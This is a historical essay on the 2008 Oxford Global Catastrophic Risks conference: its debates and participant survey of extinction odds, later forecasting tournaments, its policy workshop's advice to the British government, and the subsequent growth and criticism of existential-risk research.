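Some of the audience found the idea distasteful. According to *Rationally considering the end of the world* (Wood, 2008), they asked, "How can you gamble on mass death?" and whether it was unjust to shut other people out. Wood, who attended the conference, liked the aim but suspected that the tickets would be impractical. A reader of Hanson's blog objected that people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis.

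The complaint about gambling is weak, since a ticket holder gains a better chance of survival and causes nobody's death. Confiscation is a more serious problem. Hanson wrote in his chapter that normally honest judges might take bribes when their lives are at stake, and a ticket is worth little if no court will enforce it. Ticket prices would also reflect only the dangers that a refuge protects against. Yudkowsky argued that there is nowhere to hide from an unfriendly superintelligent AI. If he is right, fear of one would not raise ticket prices.

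Hanson accepted that ticket sales would not cover the scheme's costs and that someone would have to subsidise it. Sandberg thought the main obstacle was the expense of even a small refuge. He wondered whether it might be better to help nomadic people in remote places stay self-sufficient.

### Bias, culture and insurance

Other speakers explained why people judge these risks badly even when they have good information. Yudkowsky urged people to treat the end of the world as an engineering problem instead of a story. Hughes found old religious habits, including fatalism and the hope of a saviour, in secular predictions about technology. Rayner connected belief in catastrophe with social values, saying that egalitarian groups tend to expect it and competitive individualists do not. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor, argued that societies learn to manage familiar problems such as pollution but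 get no such practice with rare disasters. Taylor said that computer models had helped insurers price many extreme risks, but he expected them to be inadequate for new ones such as biotechnology. According to Wood, Taylor also said that worldwide reinsurance, which insures insurers, would have collapsed if a disaster on the scale of the New Orleans flood had come soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

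### The participants' guesses

FHI informally surveyed participants, asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom reported the median answers.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
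| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | – | – | 19% |

The median estimate for AI is 5 per cent both for a billion deaths and for extinction. Participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, as Yudkowsky had argued. For nuclear war, the median is 10 per cent for a billion deaths and 1 per cent for extinction, which fits the nuclear speakers' view that some people would survive.

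The median estimate for extinction by nanotechnology weapons is 5 per cent, but the median for extinction by all wars is only 4 per cent. These numbers look inconsistent, because extinction in a war fought with nanotechnology weapons would count towards both. Some participants may have been thinking of weapons used by terrorists or dictators rather than in wars, or different people may have answered the two questions.

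The estimates for the separate dangers also provide a rough check on the 19 per cent. If the dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. Counting nuclear war as part of all wars, this is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997, or about 84 per cent, which leaves about a 16 per cent chance of extinction. The remaining three points could come from dangers missing from the list. Participants added several, including totalitarian world government, climate disasters and asteroids.

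But medians do not have to combine this way. If three people each give a 30 per cent chance to a different one of three dangers and zero to the other two, the median for every danger is zero, yet everyone's total is 30 per cent. Other patterns of opinion can push the combined figure above the median total. The dangers may not be independent either, since a nuclear war could make people less able to survive a pandemic. The rough agreement between 16 and 19 shows that the answers were not wildly incoherent, but it does not make them accurate.

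There are stronger reasons to be cautious about the estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people responded, and the respondents had all chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although they noted that some people may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the medians are too high. They also warned that vivid examples and a detailed list of dangers can inflate estimates. Beard and colleagues point out that averaging many guesses removes errors only if people make different ones. The respondents had been listening to the same lectures, so they may have made similar errors.

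Sandberg and Bostrom had simply asked people for likelihoods. In his blog post that week, Sandberg wrote that doing so was "to invite cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern".

People nevertheless continued to cite the 19 per cent estimate. Aird's (2020) spreadsheet of risk estimates gives it a quality weighting of 10, against 1 for most individual estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it is close to the one in six that Ord later gave for an existential catastrophe within a century, but stresses that both are subjective. The two figures are hardly independent, since Ord worked at FHI and spoke at the conference.

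### Later surveys

The most systematic later survey of extinction risk is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They exchanged arguments, and those who persuaded others were paid. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters.

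Both figures are far below 19 per cent. Part of the difference comes from nanotechnology, which had no separate extinction question in the tournament. Leaving out the two nanotechnology rows lowers the same rough calculation for 2008 from 16 per cent to about 11. On AI, the experts' median was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at Oxford.

The tournament also had a selection problem. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is strongly interested in existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The form of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. One employee, giving a personal view, thought the wording had probably affected the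 tournament's participants less. The 2008 medians are also percentages, so the format may have affected them as well.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so it is still unclear which group to trust. Those questions were short-range, and skill at answering them may not carry over to forecasts that run to the end of the century.

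*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or a little over 800 million people, within five years. Their median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The Oxford participants' estimate of 5 per cent for a billion deaths from AI lies between the two.

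## What followed: advice to government and a research community

The day after the conference, 15 of its 24 lecturers met again in Oxford to discuss what governments, and the British government in particular, could do about the dangers they had described. Tickell chaired this policy workshop, which his Policy Foresight Programme and FHI held jointly. Only two of the 28 participants listed in Tickell's published record were government officials. Dan Hamza-Goodacre worked on adaptation to climate change at Defra, the environment department. John Tesh was a deputy director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the part of the Cabinet Office that plans for emergencies.

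### The policy workshop

Bostrom favoured precautions that would help in many different disasters, such as larger food stocks. He also wanted leaders to think through their responses in advance, because he worried that an overreaction to a terrorist attack, for example, might kill ten times as many people as the attack itself.

Hanson compared social collapse to a person who trips on one stair and falls down the whole flight. Modern societies are so specialised and interconnected that a failure in one can spread to the others. Emergency services can deal with ordinary emergencies, but a catastrophe would require much of the population to be ready. He gave the example of the advice to shelter in a doorway, which helps in a minor earthquake, but most of the damage comes from large earthquakes that bring down whole buildings.

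Potter made the most specific requests. He wanted governments to end civilian trade in highly enriched uranium, because civilian users could nearly always switch to low-enriched uranium, which is no use in a crude bomb. He complained that Britain had been "unacceptably silent" on the matter at international meetings.

Six recommendations came out of the day. The government should:

- fund more research on the most severe catastrophes that could happen in 10 to 50 years, to find out which precautions have to start soon;
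- do more in international efforts to stop the spread of nuclear material, specifically highly enriched uranium;
- plan for several catastrophes at once, and for the breakdown of civil order that might follow;
- use its planned laws on climate, water and food to create a more stable market for investment in adaptation;
- assess risks with better methods, including prediction markets, peer review and "red teams", groups that look for the weaknesses in a plan;
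- promote an international process to assess and regulate biotechnologies that could help people make biological weapons.

The advice on simultaneous disasters reflected a gap in research. Eight weeks before Lehman Brothers collapsed, someone in the discussion of climate policy pointed out that there was little work on how disasters interact, and gave the example of a financial crisis combined with major flooding.

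None of the recommendations mentions AI or nanotechnology, although respondents to the conference survey had just given superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons the highest probabilities of causing human extinction. Yudkowsky, Treder and Phoenix attended the workshop but were not listed as speakers. Bostrom named both technologies when he described the 2008 book, but gave specific policy advice only on biology and nuclear material. The request for research on disasters 10 to 50 years away could cover AI without naming it. Yudkowsky may have had little to ask of a ministry, since he had told the conference that money and regulation offered no easy solution. But Treder and Phoenix wanted urgent research, so a lack of proposals does not fully explain the omission.

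### The five-year horizon

Tesh told the workshop about the National Risk Register, a forthcoming public list of emergencies that Britain might face in the next five years. To compile it, his office had asked about 100 people around government which risks to include, then sought a consensus.

One participant objected that some of the greatest risks would not arrive within fifteen years, but that society would be much less resilient if it did not start preparing now. Tesh answered that his office was free to consider longer-term risks, and that five years was enough to anticipate most of the common risks. This was a reasonable defence of the Register as a guide to floods and storms, but it did not address the objection, which was about rare disasters that take decades to prepare for.

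In *Threats and opportunities*, Beddington (2013), the government's chief scientific adviser, noted that the Register still looked only five years ahead. He counted six influenza pandemics in 120 years and put the chance of another within 20 years at about 65 per cent. At the same rate, about 5 per cent a year, the chance within five years is only 23 per cent, so planners looking five years ahead would see another pandemic as possible rather than probable.

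The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register* (2008) also covered only emergencies in the United Kingdom, and considered worldwide disasters in terms of their effects there. The workshop came too late to change this first edition. The Cabinet Office published it on 8 August, but its pages carry typesetters' stamps from the afternoon of 17 July, a few hours before Tickell opened the conference.

### Whether the government took the advice

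Some of what the workshop asked for happened. The Climate Change Bill became law that November, though Parliament had been considering it since 2007. Highly enriched uranium received more attention at a series of Nuclear Security Summits from 2010 to 2016, in which Britain took part, but President Obama initiated these.

The closest match to the workshop's advice in Whitehall is the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012), which the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence had commissioned. Its 11 recommendations included more use of outside experts, more probabilistic analysis, and planning for linked or compounding risks. It also discussed red teams. The review strongly resembles the workshop's advice, but none of the 13 experts on its panel had lectured at the conference or attended the workshop. It described several of its techniques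 as already widely used by risk professionals, so both groups could have drawn on the same existing practices.

Officials did lengthen their planning horizon. By the time of the Cabinet Office's *2016 National Risk Assessment*, they were also considering how risks and global trends might affect Britain over the next 20 years. No document links this change to the workshop either.

FHI's influence on government is easier to trace in later years. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter in the chief scientific adviser's annual report, urged policymakers to take account of unlikely events that could cause human extinction. After the outbreak of COVID-19, Ord told a parliamentary inquiry in *Written evidence (RSK0033)* that British planning for extreme risks was "deficient in a range of key areas". Hilton told the same inquiry in *Written evidence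 (RSK0092)* that the country might still be somewhat poorly prepared for linked and compounding risks, even though the government had flagged them in its own assessment. Much the same problem had been raised at the workshop more than a decade earlier.

### Sandberg's milestone

The conference may have had more effect on the people who attended it. Sandberg calls it "an important milestone in building an academic community" around reducing risks to humanity's future, though he gives the credit jointly to the conference, the accompanying workshops and the 2008 book. He co-wrote one of the lectures and helped run the survey, and he warns readers that his history of FHI is not unbiased.

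On 14 November 2008, less than four months after the Oxford conference, three organisations held a follow-up seminar on global catastrophic risks in Mountain View, California. They were the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes directed, Treder and Phoenix's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival. IEET's *Reports from Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Mountain View CA* (2008) lists 11 speakers, four of whom had lectured in Oxford: Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Treder and Hughes. An October announcement had also advertised Bostrom and Potter, but neither is on the later list.

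The seminar shows that some of the Oxford speakers kept meeting and found new colleagues, such as Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who spoke about the risks of nuclear deterrence. It is weaker evidence that the Oxford conference had brought them together, because Hughes and Treder already ran two of the host organisations, and Hughes's report on the conference that July had introduced its organisers as "IEET's Nick Bostrom" and a new IEET fellow, Ćirković.

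Some of the lectures also became papers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg published their argument about flawed risk estimates in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010. Wiener published an article in 2016 with the title of his lecture, "The Tragedy of the Uncommons". But this research had begun before the conference. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of his whiteboard from April 2008, covered with calculations of how fast strangelets and black holes would grow inside a planet. Hanson's lecture came from a chapter he had already written. The conference gave Ord and his co-authors an audience and an opponent who knew the physics, Mangano.

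The recordings let people who had not attended follow part of the discussion. The University of Oxford gives them dates from December 2008 to August 2009. None is a lecture on AI or nanotechnology.

### The community before the conference

Much of the research community already existed by July 2008. Bostrom and Ćirković had recruited the book's contributors, including several of the lecturers. In November 2006 FHI had helped to start Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote. The blog later led to LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and AI. Ord, Sandberg and Hillerbrand already worked together at FHI.

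The conference could still have added something by bringing people together in person, which a blog and an edited book could not do. Mangano and Ord would probably not have argued in public without such an event. Dar, Napier, Cirincione and Nouri all stayed for the workshop, which suggests that specialists from older fields took the meeting seriously. But the best evidence for a large effect would be a list of people whom the conference drew into the subject, and Sandberg names none in his account of these years.

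Three of the speakers, Ord, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, continued to work on global catastrophic risks, but all three had done so before July 2008. For Ord and Sandberg, the risks were one interest among several. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and in 2020 published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk for general readers. Sandberg also continued to research the ethics of human enhancement. Hanson continued to write about the distant future alongside his work as an economist. Most of the other speakers returned to the subjects of their talks. Mangano remained a particle physicist at CERN, Potter continued to work on nuclear non-proliferation, and Cirincione ran the Ploughshares Fund until 2020. Nouri went into American science policy and later led the Federation of American Scientists.

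### The later institutions

FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind. According to Sandberg, FHI's shift toward AI began with a book on existential risk that Bostrom started in 2009. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), and Bostrom circulated an early manuscript at the 2011 conference. The 2008 conference may have encouraged Bostrom to start the book on existential risk, but Sandberg does not say so.

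The risk scholar Seth Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the United States in 2011. He had reviewed the 2008 book for *Risk Analysis* two years earlier, so he knew the Oxford group's work. That does not show that the book or the conference led him to found the institute.

The link between FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012, is firmer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped set up the centre and became its first executive director. One of its founders, the astronomer Martin Rees, had written the foreword to the 2008 book, but he was interested in the subject before the conference and had published his own book on threats to civilisation in 2003.

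*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) reports a sharp rise in academic publications from about 2010. A search of one large database found 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic risk" up to 2024. Sundaram and Mani call the analysis crude, because writers also use "existential risk" for threats to a single industry and because much of the field's work appears outside journals. The conference may have contributed to the rise, but the timing is also consistent with other explanations. Beard and Torres attribute much of the field's growth to money and recruits from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and expanded after 2009.

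FHI's largest grant, £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018, was ten times what James Martin's school had given it from 2006 to 2012 through its first multi-year grant and extensions. The institute grew to about 40 staff. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, but this is only one side's account. By the time FHI closed, several of its projects and many of its former staff were established elsewhere.

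### Historians and critics

Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper. Their section on the field's early years discusses the 2008 book but not the conference. They divide the field's history into three overlapping "waves" of thought. The conference belongs to the first, which they trace to two beliefs. One was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The other was a form of utilitarianism that holds that more happy lives make the world better, so extinction would prevent an enormous amount of future good.

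Most people do not share these beliefs. Beard and Torres argue that the early researchers' commitment to them confined the work to a few dangers from technology and made it harder to cooperate with other scholars. They also criticize the early method of tracing each disaster from a single cause, because a modest shock can do enormous harm to an already fragile society. Cremer and Kemp (2024) go further in *Democratising Risk*, calling the dominant approach "techno-utopian" and undemocratic because researchers who speak for humanity rely on values that most of humanity does not hold. They add that the approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to the risks.

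The criticism fits the organisers better than it fits their programme. All but one of the 24 lecturers were men, and all worked in western Europe, the United States or Israel. Bostrom and Hughes had both helped lead the organised transhumanist movement. But only two of the 21 lectures were mainly about AI or nanotechnology. Beard and Torres cite Karin Kuhlemann's complaint that researchers prefer sudden, dramatic dangers to slow ones such as soil erosion, water scarcity, species loss and population growth. Tickell's keynote was about these slow dangers. At the workshop, Hanson's falling man and the advice on simultaneous disasters were early versions of the argument about fragile societies.

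The ethical criticisms have also drawn replies. Beard and Torres accept that unpopular values do not make the field's claims false, and that every mainstream ethical theory seems to treat causing human extinction as a grave wrong. A person can therefore want to prevent extinction without being a utilitarian or a transhumanist. The 2008 book's definition of a global catastrophe requires neither belief, since it depends on serious harm to human well-being. Sandberg's defence is practical. He recalls that many of FHI's topics were once derided and became respectable some years later, and he sees the institute's role as supporting such ideas until others took them up.

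The research community has since widened. In September 2024, five months after FHI closed, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024) included talks on floods in the Himalayas, Latin America's role in managing catastrophic risk and African perspectives on existential risk. Sandberg, by then at a research centre in Stockholm, was the only lecturer from 2008 on the programme and spoke on a panel about the field's recent history. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain still accounted for about 65 per cent of the recent literature and authors in Africa for about 1 per cent. They knew of no institution in Africa or Asia devoted explicitly to these risks.
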